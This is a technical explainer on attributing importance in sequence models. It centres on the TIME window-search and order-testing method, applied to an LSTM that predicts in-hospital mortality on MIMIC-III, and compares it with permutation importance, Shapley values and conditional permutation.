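# Explaining Sequence Models by Time Windows and the Order of Values Within Them

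## Sequence models and the two ways of explaining them

A sequence model takes values that come in an order, such as the words of a sentence, the payments on a bank card or the hourly readings from a hospital patient, and computes a prediction from them. Many of these models are neural networks, whose behavior depends on a very large set of learned numbers. We can't see which parts of the input a prediction depends on by looking at those numbers. Explanation methods try to show this by scoring parts of the input, either each position in the sequence (a timestep) separately or a run of consecutive timesteps (a window) as a unit.

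The running example comes from intensive care. In *Multitask learning and benchmarking with clinical time series data*, Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2019) trained networks that read the first 48 hours of a patient's stay in an intensive care unit (ICU) and output the probability that the patient will die in hospital. The input covers 17 clinical variables, including heart rate, blood pressure, glucose, pH and the Glasgow coma scale, which rates how responsive a patient is. A doctor who sees a high probability will want to know which measurements and hours produced it, and whether the model responded to one bad reading or a steady decline. In *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models*, Sood and Craven (2022) analyzed one of these networks with TIME, their own method for finding important time windows.

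### How a recurrent network carries information forward

The network in this case is recurrent: it works through the hours one at a time and keeps a running list of numbers, the hidden state, which it updates at every hour. The update is easiest to see in the gated recurrent unit (GRU), for which Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values*, give a rule equivalent to

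$$h_t = h_{t-1} + z_t \odot (\tilde h_t - h_{t-1}) .$$

Here $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state from the hour before, $\tilde h_t$ is a candidate for the new state, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The network computes the candidate and the update gate $z_t$, whose entries are between 0 and 1, from the new readings and the old state. Where the gate is 0.1, the new entry is nine tenths of the old entry plus one tenth of the candidate. If the gate stays at 0.1 for 20 hours, about 12% of the original entry is left. The running case uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which keeps a second list of numbers as its memory and has separate gates for how much to keep and how much to add. After hour 48, the network takes a weighted sum of the final hidden state's entries and converts it to a probability.

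A reading from hour 5 can affect the prediction only through the hidden state, so an explanation that varies only the latest input will miss it. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021) raises this problem for a GRU that detects bank fraud. When that model flagged a fraud, the most recent event contributed only 41% of the score on average. The updates also make the network potentially sensitive to order, because the same 48 readings in a different order will generally produce a different final state. One has to test whether a particular trained network uses that order.

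### The MIMIC-III records

The patients come from MIMIC-III, a database used in several of the studies on explaining sequence models. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes the records of 38,597 adults and their 53,423 ICU stays at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston from 2001 to 2012. Vital signs appear about once an hour. Laboratory results are much sparser, with an average of 380 measurements per hospital admission compared with 4,579 charted observations. Researchers get access after they complete a course on protecting human subjects and sign a data use agreement. The successor, MIMIC-IV, is larger, with about 364,627 people and 94,458 ICU stays according to *M3*, a 2026 paper on querying it with language models. Some recent work, such as *Swarm Learning And Clinical Data*, still uses MIMIC-III alongside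 MIMIC-IV. Both databases come from the same hospital, so similar results on the two are not evidence that a model would behave the same way elsewhere.

Raw records are too irregular to feed to a network directly, and how they are cleaned affects what an explanation can mean. Harutyunyan and colleagues kept the 21,139 stays that lasted at least 48 hours, of which 2,797 (13.23%) ended in death. They divided each stay into one-hour steps and kept the last measurement of each variable in each hour. If an hour had no measurement, they carried the previous value forward, or used a preset normal value (86 for heart rate) if there was no previous one. They also added a "mask" for each variable, which is 1 if the variable was measured in that hour and 0 if its value was filled in.

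After this the 17 variables occupy 76 columns: 12 for the numeric variables, 47 for the category codes of the other five, and 17 masks. Papers call all 76 columns features, but a high score on a mask reflects whether staff measured a variable, not the value they found. Such a score need not be a mistake, since Che and colleagues found that how often a variable is missing correlates with mortality. Carrying values forward also means that neighboring hours often hold exactly the same number.

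Other groups prepared the same database differently. For example, *What went wrong and when?* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) used a different target and 28 measurements instead of 17.

| Study | Input | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Harutyunyan and colleagues | 17 variables in 76 columns, first 48 hours, 21,139 ICU stays | Death in hospital |
| Che and colleagues | 99 features, first 48 hours, 19,714 admissions | Death |
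| Tonekaboni and colleagues | 8 vital signs, 20 laboratory tests, plus age, gender and ethnicity | Death within the next 48 hours |

Differences in preparation alone could make two of these studies disagree about which measurements matter. It is much safer to compare explanation methods within one study, on one model.

### From a block of data to 3,648 scores

The prepared data form a three-dimensional block of $M$ instances (here, ICU stays), $D$ features and $L$ timesteps. The entry $x^{(i)}_{j,k}$ is the value of feature $j$ at timestep $k$ for instance $i$. Most explanation methods take a flat table, with one row per instance and one column per input. The usual fix is to unroll the block, so that "heart rate at hour 30" becomes one column and "heart rate at hour 31" another. With 76 features and 48 hours, the table has 3,648 columns, so an explanation of one prediction is a list of 3,648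 scores.

Unrolling makes it possible to use every standard method. But the table no longer records that hour 30 comes just before hour 31, so a method applied to it treats heart rate at hour 30 as no more closely related to heart rate at hour 31 than to pH at hour 2.

### What a score describes

An attribution is a number that measures how much one part of the input contributed to a model's output or accuracy. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 existing methods all simulate removing inputs, but differ in how they remove an input, which model behavior they measure, and how they summarize the results into a score.

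Local explanations concern one prediction, such as the risk for a single patient, and are what a doctor treating that patient needs. Global explanations concern the model's behavior over a whole data set and are more useful to a hospital deciding whether to install the model.

A separate choice is whether to score a feature by the change in the model's output or in its error. Suppose the model gives a patient a 0.6 risk of death, and replacing the blood pressure readings with uninformative values lowers the risk to 0.2. The output-based score for blood pressure is 0.4, whatever happened to the patient. An error-based score also depends on the outcome. If the patient died, the squared error was $(1-0.6)^2 = 0.16$ with blood pressure and $(1-0.2)^2 = 0.64$ without it, so blood pressure reduced the error by 0.48. If the patient survived, the errors were 0.36 and 0.04, so blood pressure increased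 the error by 0.32.

Averaged over many patients, the two kinds of score can differ greatly. If a model reacts strongly to a feature that has no real bearing on survival, the feature changes the output a great deal but does not improve accuracy. Output-based scores are therefore better for finding what drives the model, while error-based scores are better for finding medically useful signals, which is roughly why Sood and Craven chose error.

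### Permutation importance

The simplest global, error-based score goes back to Leo Breiman's 2001 work on random forests. Take one column of the table, shuffle it so that each patient receives another patient's value, leave everything else alone, and see how much the error rises:

$$I(j)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big[L\big(y^{(i)},\,f(x^{(i)}_{j\leftarrow\pi(i)})\big)-L\big(y^{(i)},\,f(x^{(i)})\big)\Big].$$

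Here $f$ is the model, $y^{(i)}$ is the true outcome, $L$ is the error on one instance, and $x^{(i)}_{j\leftarrow\pi(i)}$ is the record of patient $i$ with column $j$ taken from patient $\pi(i)$. In practice one repeats the shuffle several times and averages the results. The method works for any model that one can run, without retraining.

In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) use the ratio of the two errors instead of the difference, so a value of 2 means the error doubles and 1 means the model does not rely on the column. The ratio can fall below 1, for instance when a model has learned that a feature raises the risk but in the data it lowers it. They also stress that the score describes only one model. Another model with nearly the same accuracy may rely on different columns, so a low score does not show that a measurement is medically irrelevant.

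The more serious problem is that shuffling creates impossible records. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give the example of children who are retired. The model was not trained on anything like these records, so its error on them may have little to do with how it treats real ones. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) found that scores could be very misleading when the features were correlated and the model was flexible, such as a random forest or neural network. Linear models gave accurate scores whatever the correlation. The features in an unrolled hospital record are correlated, and the sequence models trained on them are flexible. If only hour 30 of a steady heart rate is shuffled, the patient's pulse may go 72, 71, 140, 73.

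### The Shapley value

Permutation importance removes one input while all the others stay in place, which causes a problem with duplicates. If hours 30 and 31 hold the same number and the model needs only one of them, removing either changes nothing, and both score zero. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, avoids this by considering every order in which one could add the inputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the formula for $d$ inputs as

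$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

$N$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is a group of inputs that are present, and $v(S)$ is the quantity to explain when only that group is present. The term in brackets is what input $i$ adds to the group. The fraction is the chance that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random order.

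With two inputs there are only four groups. Suppose the model predicts a risk of 0.10 with neither heart rate nor blood pressure, 0.20 with heart rate alone, 0.30 with blood pressure alone, and 0.60 with both. Heart rate adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.20. Blood pressure adds 0.20 or 0.40, so its value is 0.30. The two values sum to 0.50, because Shapley values always sum to the difference between the prediction with all inputs and the prediction with none. The duplicate hours would each receive half of the credit.

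The amount of computation grows very fast with the number of inputs, because an exact result needs $v$ for every group, and 3,648 inputs have more than $10^{1,098}$ groups. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around 20 inputs, beyond which one has to sample orders or merge inputs.

The values also depend on what "absent" means. A common choice is to replace absent inputs with values from a fixed baseline. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each input gets ½, but with a baseline of (1, 0), the first input gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both answers are correct, because each is relative to a different baseline. For a patient, the baseline might be a healthy adult or the average person in intensive care, and a heart rate of 100 could look important against the first and ordinary against the second.

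Shapley values are most familiar as local, output-based scores, but $v$ can be any function of a set of features. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) applies them to a model's error over a data set, under the name SAGE. SAGE is a global, error-based score like permutation importance, but it treats duplicate features more fairly and takes much more computing time.

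### Windows, and what one can ask about them

A window is a run of consecutive timesteps, such as heart rate from hour 25 to hour 48, that one can swap or remove as a whole. Scoring the whole window can give a different answer from scoring its 24 hours separately. Suppose, as an idealized case, that a model outputs the average heart rate over those 24 hours, that this average is the correct answer, and that each patient's heart rate is constant. Swapping in another patient's value at one hour moves the average by 1/24 of the difference between the two patients, so squared error rises by 1/576 of the squared difference. Swapping the whole window raises squared error by the full squared difference. The 24 single-hour scores therefore add up to only 1/24 of the window's score. Someone reading them one at a time could easily conclude that heart rate hardly matters, even though the model uses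 no other input.

Once windows are available, a full explanation of a feature's importance has to answer three questions: whether the model uses the feature, which stretch of time it uses, and whether the order of values within that stretch matters. Sood and Craven illustrate these questions with a model that has four features. The model ignores one feature and uses another evenly over the whole sequence. It uses each of the other two only over a certain stretch of time, and the order of values within that stretch matters for just one of them.

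A model can use the values in a time window without using their order. If one patient's heart rates are 80, 90, 100 and 110 and another's are 110, 100, 90 and 80, a model that averages them gives both patients the same risk, while a model that responds to the trend gives them different risks. Swapping the window between patients raises the error of either model because it changes both the values and their order. Telling the models apart requires keeping each patient's own values and rearranging them.

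Sood and Craven regard one window per feature as easier to interpret than scattered hours, which is partly a claim about human readers. One window is certainly shorter to report. A sequence of 48 hours contains 1,176 possible windows, counting single hours, so the 76 features together have 89,376. Scoring them all would take far more work than scoring 3,648 timesteps, so a practical method has to search for a window without scoring every one.

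## Finding the important window by swapping values between examples

TIME assumes that each feature has a single window that matters and searches for its start and end, which avoids scoring every window. Sood and Craven score a window much as permutation importance scores a column, except that they copy values for a whole run of hours from one patient to another. To score heart rate over hours 30 to 40, they replace those eleven readings in patient A's record with patient B's readings from the same hours. The rest of A's record stays the same, and the change in the model's error contributes to the score.

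The full score averages this change over all $M$ patients and over several random pairings of patients:

$$I(j,[k_1,k_2])=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{\pi\in P}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(y^{(i)},f(X^{(i)}_{j,[k_1,k_2]\leftarrow\pi(i)})\big)-\mathcal{L}\big(y^{(i)},f(X^{(i)})\big)\Big].$$

Here $j$ is the feature, $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the first and last timesteps of the window, $\mathcal{L}$ is the error on one patient, and $P$ is the set of random pairings. In each pairing, patient $\pi(i)$ supplies the replacement window for patient $i$. A window that covers all $L$ timesteps gives the feature's total score. Sood and Craven used 50 pairings on synthetic data and 200 on the intensive care model. They looked for a window only if the feature's total score was significantly higher than expected by chance.

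### Searching from both ends

Sood and Craven divide a feature's sequence into an unimportant stretch at the start, the important window, and an unimportant stretch at the end. Either outer stretch can be empty. TIME looks for the longest outer stretches $W$ that satisfy

$$I(j,W)<\frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,I(j,[1,L]),$$

and whatever is left in the middle is the important window. The user sets $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At $\gamma=0.9$, each outer stretch must score less than 5% of the feature's total.

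TIME finds the boundaries by binary search, which roughly halves the range of possible answers at each step. The search for the start stretch begins with half the sequence, and the search for the end stretch begins one timestep after the start of the important window. Take a sequence of 8 timesteps and a model that averages timesteps 5 to 7 and ignores the rest. Suppose those three timesteps always hold the same value, which is the correct answer. Swapping one of them then gives a score of 11% of the total, and swapping two gives 44%, as derived below.

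| Step | Timesteps swapped | Important ones among them | Share of total score | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–4 | none | 0% | try a longer start stretch |
| 2 | 1–6 | 5, 6 | 44% | too long |
| 3 | 1–5 | 5 | 11% | too long, so the start stretch is 1–4 |
| 4 | 6–8 | 6, 7 | 44% | too long |
| 5 | 8 | none | 0% | try a longer end stretch |
| 6 | 7–8 | 7 | 11% | too long, so the end stretch is 8 |

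This leaves timesteps 5 to 7, the true window. The search required six scores, plus one for the whole feature and one for the final window, for a total of eight. Scoring every possible window in a sequence of 8 timesteps would require 36. With 48 hourly timesteps, finding each boundary takes about six scores, so each feature needs about 14 instead of 1,176.

Raising $\gamma$ lowers the threshold to 2.5% at 0.95 and 0.5% at 0.99. The stretches outside the window then have to be less important, so the window gets longer. If timestep 4 in the example also accounted for 2% of the total effect, it would fall outside the window at $\gamma=0.9$ and inside it at 0.99.

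Sood and Craven let the user choose $\gamma$ according to how concise the explanation should be. They set it to 0.99 on synthetic data and 0.9 on the intensive care model, though their 2021 preprint used 0.95 for that model. Window lengths found with different values of $\gamma$ are therefore not comparable. A very high $\gamma$ also requires precise scores. If the choice of random pairings alone changes a score by 1% of the total, the window boundary will be partly random at a threshold of 0.5%.

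### Why the timesteps move together

The earlier heart rate example, in which the single-hour scores added up to far less than the window's score, is one case of a general rule. Suppose $n$ timesteps hold identical copies of a signal $s$ with variance 1, the target equals $s$, and the model averages the copies. Its error is zero. Now replace $m$ of the copies with those of another patient, whose signal is $s'$. The prediction becomes $s+\frac{m}{n}(s'-s)$, so the squared error is $\frac{m^2}{n^2}(s'-s)^2$. For two independent signals with variance 1, the average of $(s'-s)^2$ is 2. The score is therefore

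$$I=\frac{2m^2}{n^2}.$$

With $n$ copies, swapping one gives a score of $2/n^2$ and swapping all of them gives 2. When $n=10$, swapping each copy separately gives 0.02, and these ten scores sum to 0.2, a tenth of the score for swapping all ten together. When $n=3$, swapping one copy gives 1/9 of the total score and swapping two gives 4/9, as in the worked search. The hospital data contain many such copies because measurements are carried forward.

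The joint score also doesn't depend on how the model divides its weight among the copies. A model that put all its weight on the first copy would make the same predictions. That copy would then score 2 and the other nine would each score zero, but swapping all ten would still score 2. Scores for single hours can therefore depend on how training happened to divide the weight, even though the division doesn't affect any real prediction.

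The supplement to Sood and Craven's preprint gives a more general result. If $g_W$ is the part of the model's output that comes from the window and $g_{\overline W}$ is the part that comes from the same feature's other timesteps, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[I(W)]=2\big[\operatorname{cov}(Y,g_W)-\operatorname{cov}(g_W,g_{\overline W})\big],$$

where $Y$ is the target. The first covariance measures how closely the window's contribution follows the target. The second subtracts the overlap between that contribution and the rest of the feature's. For one of ten identical copies, the first is 0.1 and the second is 0.09, which gives $2\times0.01=0.02$. For all ten, nothing is left outside the window, so the score is $2\times1=2$.

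The result requires squared error, features that are independent of one another, and a model that adds up separate contributions from each feature and from the timesteps inside and outside the window. An LSTM fails the last condition because its gates multiply quantities that depend on different hours and different features. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining why correlated timesteps get low scores when measured separately than for predicting a real network's scores.

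The idea of swapping correlated inputs as a unit is older than TIME. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre, 2013) showed that when two inputs are equally correlated with the outcome and scored separately, raising the correlation between them from 0 to 0.9 cuts each score to about 28% of its former value. Their 2014 paper, *Grouped variable importance with random forests*, applied the same shuffle to every variable in a group, so that values belonging together stayed together. In one of their simulations, four variables determined the outcome, with weights of 3.5, 3, 2.5 and 2.5, and the two strongest each had ten near-copies among the inputs. When the variables were scored separately, a random forest gave the two strongest much lower scores than the two weaker ones.

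Sood and Craven built more directly on their own earlier work with Kyubin Lee, *Understanding Learned Models by Identifying Important Features at the Right Resolution* (2018), which arranged features in a tree of groups and tested each group before its members. In one application, the features were 547 blocks of a herpes virus genome, the groups were neighboring blocks, and the model predicted the severity of an eye disease in mice. The method narrowed the important regions down to 40. Six of these were groups in which no smaller part passed the test by itself, so testing only single blocks would have missed them.

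Lee and colleagues also suggested grouping features by time, such as diseases of the esophagus within the past year, but left this for future work. TIME adds such groups and finds them by searching, so nobody has to draw up a tree beforehand. The Python package anamod, *Feature Importance Analysis of Models*, contains the method and replaces the library from the earlier paper.

### Scores that do not add up

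Swapping a window's values together solves the problem for the whole window, but the search must also score stretches that contain only part of it. Sood and Craven note that the scores are not additive, so the reported window may have less than a share $\gamma$ of the feature's total score. The formula for identical copies shows that the shortfall can be large.

For slowly changing measurements, a low $\gamma$ can make the window much too short. Suppose the earlier model, which averages heart rate over hours 25 to 48, is applied to patients whose heart rates are constant. Five of those 24 hours score $25/576$, or 4.3% of the total, which is under the 5% threshold, so the search puts hours 25 to 29 in the start stretch and hours 44 to 48 in the end stretch. It reports hours 30 to 43, only 14 of the 24 hours the model uses, and that window scores 34% of the total. At $\gamma=0.99$, the search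 drops one hour at each end, and the reported window, hours 26 to 47, scores 84%.

Sood and Craven expect the error to go the other way. They argue that an outer stretch reaching into the important window will probably get an inflated score, because the swap breaks the correlations between the window's timesteps. The search will then shorten the stretch. This happens in a model that responds to change. Suppose a model correctly predicts the difference between the values at hours 5 and 6, which each have variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.9. Swapping both hours gives a score of 0.4, because the difference between them is usually small. Swapping only hour 5 gives a score of 2, five times as much. An outer stretch that included hour 5 would therefore score far above any threshold, and the search would shorten it to the correct boundary.

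Whether partial windows score too high or too low thus depends on the model's behavior, which is what we are trying to find out. Running the search at several values of $\gamma$ would be sensible. If a window grows a lot between $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, it has no sharp edge, and reporting its exact first and last hours would be misleading.

### One window on a shared clock

A model may also use two separate periods of the same feature. Gregorutti and colleagues trained random forests to predict landing distance from 23 flight parameters, recorded over the last 512 seconds of 1,868 flights, and scored the inputs in groups by time. Altitude mattered from 460 to 400 seconds before touchdown and again in the last 60 seconds, which matched the views of safety experts. In the first period the aircraft has to level off before its final approach, and being too high in either period can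 lead to a long landing.

TIME can report only one window per feature. If both periods scored above the threshold, it would return a single window of 460 seconds, 340 of which lie in the gap between them. Sood and Craven consider this a graceful failure, since the merged window contains both periods. But a reader could not tell it from one long important period, and the two cases would call for rather different advice to a pilot. Swapping only the middle of a reported window takes little computation and can help check for a gap, although a low score there could also come from correlated timesteps.

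The sequences must also have the same length, regular timesteps and a common starting point, because hour 30 of one patient replaces hour 30 of another. The hospital data meet these conditions only because Harutyunyan and colleagues prepared them that way. A common starting point suits a model that depends on the time since admission better than one that responds to an event whenever it occurs. If a model reacts to a sudden fever, and fevers start at hour 10 in some patients and hour 35 in others, the window has to cover both times, even though each patient's fever was short. Sood and Craven propose lining up records by calendar date or by the patient's age in future versions, but neither would help with the fevers, which would require lining up records by when the fever starts.

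### Records that could not exist

All of these scores depend on the model's error on records that no patient ever had. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, explain why that error can be misleading. They trained models on two strongly correlated inputs, only the first of which affected the outcome. Shuffling one input produced combinations far from the training data, such as a very high first value with a very low second one. For these combinations, a random forest averages the nearest training examples, which some trees choose by the first input and others by the second. The second input is therefore scored as important even though it doesn't affect the outcome. Neural networks extrapolate erratically instead. A hundred networks trained on the same data agreed where there were data but diverged elsewhere, which adds to the measured error.

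The same objection applies to window swaps, but less strongly than to swaps of single timesteps. The values inside a swapped window are a continuous stretch of a real patient's record, so unrealistic jumps can occur only at the window's edges. The outer stretches in TIME's search have just one edge inside the sequence. However, the swapped values can still conflict with the patient's other features. For example, a patient with normal blood pressure may receive ten hours of heart rate from someone in shock, a combination the network may never have seen.

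In the intensive care data, each possible value of a categorical variable, such as a part of the coma scale, has its own column, which is 1 when that value applies and 0 otherwise. Sood and Craven analyzed the 76 columns as separate features, so swapping one category column between patients can leave a patient with two scores for the same part of the coma scale, or with none.

### Grouped and conditional swaps

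The simplest solution is to swap related features together, which TIME allows. One could move all the columns for a coma score, along with the mask that records whether staff measured it, without creating an impossible score. The result is less detailed, because a group's importance score doesn't show which member the model used. At the extreme, swapping the entire record would be perfectly realistic but wouldn't show the importance of any part of it. Grouping works well where the groups are obvious, as with category columns. It is harder to apply to heart rate and blood pressure, which are correlated but which a doctor would want to see separately.

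Conditional permutation keeps the features separate and restricts the replacement to values that are plausible given the rest of the record. Borgonovo and colleagues developed a version for tables. It first converts each column to a bell-shaped scale by rank and predicts the column of interest from all the others. It then shuffles only the prediction errors between rows, adds them back to the predictions, and converts the results to the original scale. No value can fall outside the observed range. The new rows follow the same distribution as the real ones if the dependence between columns takes a form called a Gaussian copula.

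Unrealistic inputs can greatly distort scores. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a regression with interactions to Boston house values. Unrestricted shuffling gave one feature a score of about 220, although the variance of the house values was only 84. Their restricted shuffle lowered the score to 0.72. A second restricted method, which uses artificial copies called knockoffs that imitate the correlations among the real columns, lowered it only to 54, 75 times the score from the first method. Restricting the shuffle changed little for a random forest on the same data, so the distortion can depend on the model.

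Conditional scores can also miss an input that the model relies on heavily, because they measure only the information that the input adds to the others. In the constant heart rate example, hours 1 to 24 determine the values in hours 25 to 48. The only plausible replacement for the later window is its own values, so its conditional score is zero, even though the model uses only that window.

A test case with ten inputs shows the same difference with less extreme numbers. When two inputs with equal weights had a correlation of 0.9, the value that Borgonovo and colleagues treat as correct for each fell from 0.167 to 0.033. Unrestricted scores from a linear model stayed close to the old value. They call this an error, but on my reading of their setup, the higher score seems to be the right account of what the model uses, because the model's weights had not changed.

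Hooker, Mentch and Zhou favor methods that train a second model, for instance one that never sees the feature, and compare the two models' errors. In data on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked as important under ordinary shuffling but as quite unimportant once they retrained the model on shuffled temperatures. Retraining avoids strange inputs. But the new model can make up for the lost feature by using others, so the comparison measures how well the outcome can be predicted without the feature, not how much the original model relies on it. This is a serious drawback when explaining a model that a hospital already uses.

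Sood and Craven list conditional permutation as future work, and note in their preprint that it is still difficult to estimate the necessary distributions for temporal data accurately and efficiently. A replacement for 20 hours of heart rate values has to fit the hours on either side and 75 other features, which is harder than the routine task of predicting one column from a few others.

Work from 2026 on global explanations of time series mostly uses other methods. *L2GTX* (2026), which describes global methods for time-series classifiers as still limited, first explains individual predictions, then clusters the events found in them into a summary for each class. *TempShap* (2026) applies the error-based approach to forecasting, with a separate Shapley score for each input feature, each time lag and each point in the forecast. This gives much finer detail than one window per feature, but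 leaves many more numbers to read. *Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series* (2026) combines error-based scores with more careful ways of filling in absent values, a step it describes as "largely heuristic" in explanations of time series.

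## Testing whether the order of values matters

Once TIME has found a window, it tests whether the order of the values inside it matters. For heart rate over hours 30 to 40, the test shuffles patient A's own eleven readings among those hours, leaves the rest of the record unchanged, and measures how much the model's error rises. The idea is older than TIME. Sood and Craven cite biologists who shuffled time series of gene activity in 2002 and 2006 to detect daily rhythms.

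### Shuffling a patient's own values

The order score has the same form as the window score:

$$I_{\text{order}}(j,[k_1,k_2])=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{\sigma\in R}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(y^{(i)},f(X^{(i)}_{j,\sigma})\big)-\mathcal{L}\big(y^{(i)},f(X^{(i)})\big)\Big].$$

Here $\sigma$ is a rearrangement of timesteps $k_1$ to $k_2$, $R$ is a random set of such rearrangements, and $X^{(i)}_{j,\sigma}$ is the record of patient $i$ with the values of feature $j$ rearranged by $\sigma$.

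Suppose a window contains the values 1, 2 and 3, which can be arranged in six orders. Of three example models, one outputs the maximum, another the mean, and the third the last value minus the first.

| Order | Maximum | Mean | Last minus first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 2 | −2 |

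Shuffling the values doesn't change their maximum or mean, so it can't raise the error of a model that computes either one. The output of a model that subtracts the first value from the last depends on the order and averages 0 over the six orders. If the correct answer is 2, shuffling raises this model's squared error from 0 to an average of 6.

Swapping in the window of a patient whose values are 6, 5 and 4 would change all three outputs, to 6, 5 and −2, so a swap can't distinguish these models.

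The two tests together have four possible results. If neither raises the error, the model gains no accuracy from the window. If only the swap raises it, the model uses the values but not their order, as it would if it took their maximum or mean. If both raise it, the order contributes too. The fourth result is that only the shuffle raises the error, but a model can't depend on the order of the values without depending on the values, because a model that gives the same output whatever the window contains can't respond to a shuffle.

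A window can score zero on the swap test but not on the order test. For example, if a model uses the last value minus the first and every patient's window reads 1, 2, 3, swapping windows between patients changes nothing, but shuffling the values within a window can change the output. A feature with the same daily cycle in every patient would behave like this. TIME would miss the effect of order here, because it runs the order test only on windows whose swap score is significant.

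### Order across the whole sequence

Sood and Craven distinguish order inside the window from order across the whole sequence. Suppose a model outputs a patient's average heart rate over the last four of eight hours, and the rate is 60 for the first four hours and 100 for the last four. The output is 100, and shuffling the last four hours doesn't change it. But shuffling all eight brings earlier readings into the window and lowers the output to 80 on average.

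The same thing happens with any feature whose window is shorter than the sequence. If a patient's values vary at all, shuffling the whole sequence puts different values in the window, even when the values inside and outside it have the same distribution. Sood and Craven attribute the effect to a difference between those two distributions, which their synthetic data had, but the effect doesn't require one.

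A whole-sequence shuffle therefore mostly detects that the model treats some hours differently from others. In the intensive care model, nearly all the important windows cover the later part of the stay, so this test would probably flag almost every important feature, including any that the model only averages.

### What a rise in error can mean

TIME found 31 important features in the intensive care model, and the order test flagged the windows of some of them. For these features, Sood and Craven suggest, the model "may be picking up on trends". But the test can also flag a window when the model uses the value at only one timestep. If a window has four timesteps and the model uses only the value at timestep 3, a random shuffle puts another timestep's value there three times in four. The error therefore rises, even though the model's output doesn't depend on whether the heart rate is rising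 or falling.

The synthetic models that Sood and Craven used to check the test don't separate these cases. Their order-sensitive models take weighted averages, some with random weights. With weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the values 1, 2, 3 give 2.1 and the values 3, 2, 1 give 1.9, but it would be odd to say that this model detects a trend. Success on these models shows that the test can detect when a model treats positions unequally, which includes responding to trends but also many other behaviors.

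The model that reads only timestep 3 also illustrates what happens when a window is too wide. Suppose a reported window has $N$ timesteps, the model averages $n$ of them, and that average is the correct answer. If the values are independent with variance 1, swapping the window between patients gives an average squared error of $2/n$. After a shuffle, some of the original values are still among the $n$ that the model reads, which lowers the figure to $2/n-2/N$. The order score, as a share of the swap score, is

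$$\frac{2/n-2/N}{2/n}=1-\frac{n}{N}.$$

For one timestep out of four, the share is 75%. For a model that averages ten hours of a twelve-hour window, it is 17%, even though order is irrelevant to a plain average. Real heart rates change slowly, which makes the effect smaller, but even a small effect is detectable with enough patients. A high $\gamma$ in the window search makes extra hours more likely. They are also more likely when a model uses two separate periods, because TIME merges them into one window and the shuffle then moves values out of the gap. Repeating the test on a slightly narrower window is an easy way to check for extra hours at the edges.

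Carrying values forward can hide a model's use of order. If staff measured a patient's pH once before the window and not again, every hour in the window holds the same number, and shuffling the hours changes nothing. If pH changes within the window for only one patient in ten, the average rise in error is about a tenth of what it would be if pH changed for every patient. A negative result for a rarely measured variable is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores that variable's trend.

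When a carried-forward value does change, shuffling can make the record unrealistic. For example, a pH of 7.4 for six hours followed by 7.2 for six hours becomes a series of rapid jumps between the two. The mask column still marks the original measurement times, so the pH now changes at hours with no measurement. These unrealistic records may cause part of the rise in error.

### Reversing, shifting and shuffling in blocks

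Other rearrangements can narrow down what the model responds to. The table shows the outputs of four simple models for the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and for four altered versions. "Total movement" adds up the absolute changes between neighboring values.

| Model | Original: 1, 2, 3, 4 | Shuffled: 2, 4, 1, 3 | Reversed: 4, 3, 2, 1 | Halves exchanged: 3, 4, 1, 2 | Raised by 10: 11, 12, 13, 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
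| Mean | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Value at timestep 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 13 |
| Last minus first | 3 | 1 | −3 | −1 | 3 |
| Total movement | 3 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

Shuffling distinguishes the mean from the other models but doesn't distinguish the others from one another. Reversal keeps neighboring values together and changes only the direction, so it flips the sign of last minus first and leaves total movement unchanged. Raising every value by the same amount changes the output of the model that uses the value at timestep 3, but not the outputs of models that depend only on differences. If a model depends only on a trend, its output should change under reversal but not under the increase. The increase has to be small enough to be realistic, perhaps five beats per minute for heart rate.

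Results also depend on whether the task requires order. *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models* (2025) compares forward, reversed and shuffled video, with 16 frames per clip, for three models that answer questions about videos. Changing the frame order affected results much more on some sets of questions than on others, and had very little effect on one set, VITATECS. Even a model that can use order would show no effect on questions that don't require it.

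Exchanging the two halves is a circular shift, which moves every value along by the same number of steps and wraps the end around to the start. This changes the values' positions but keeps all neighbors together except at the join, where the original end meets the original start. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) describes such shifts as a restricted form of permutation test that preserves the dependence between nearby values, which free shuffling destroys. The join can be a problem when the data have a trend. In the table, it puts 4 next to 1, a jump that the original doesn't contain.

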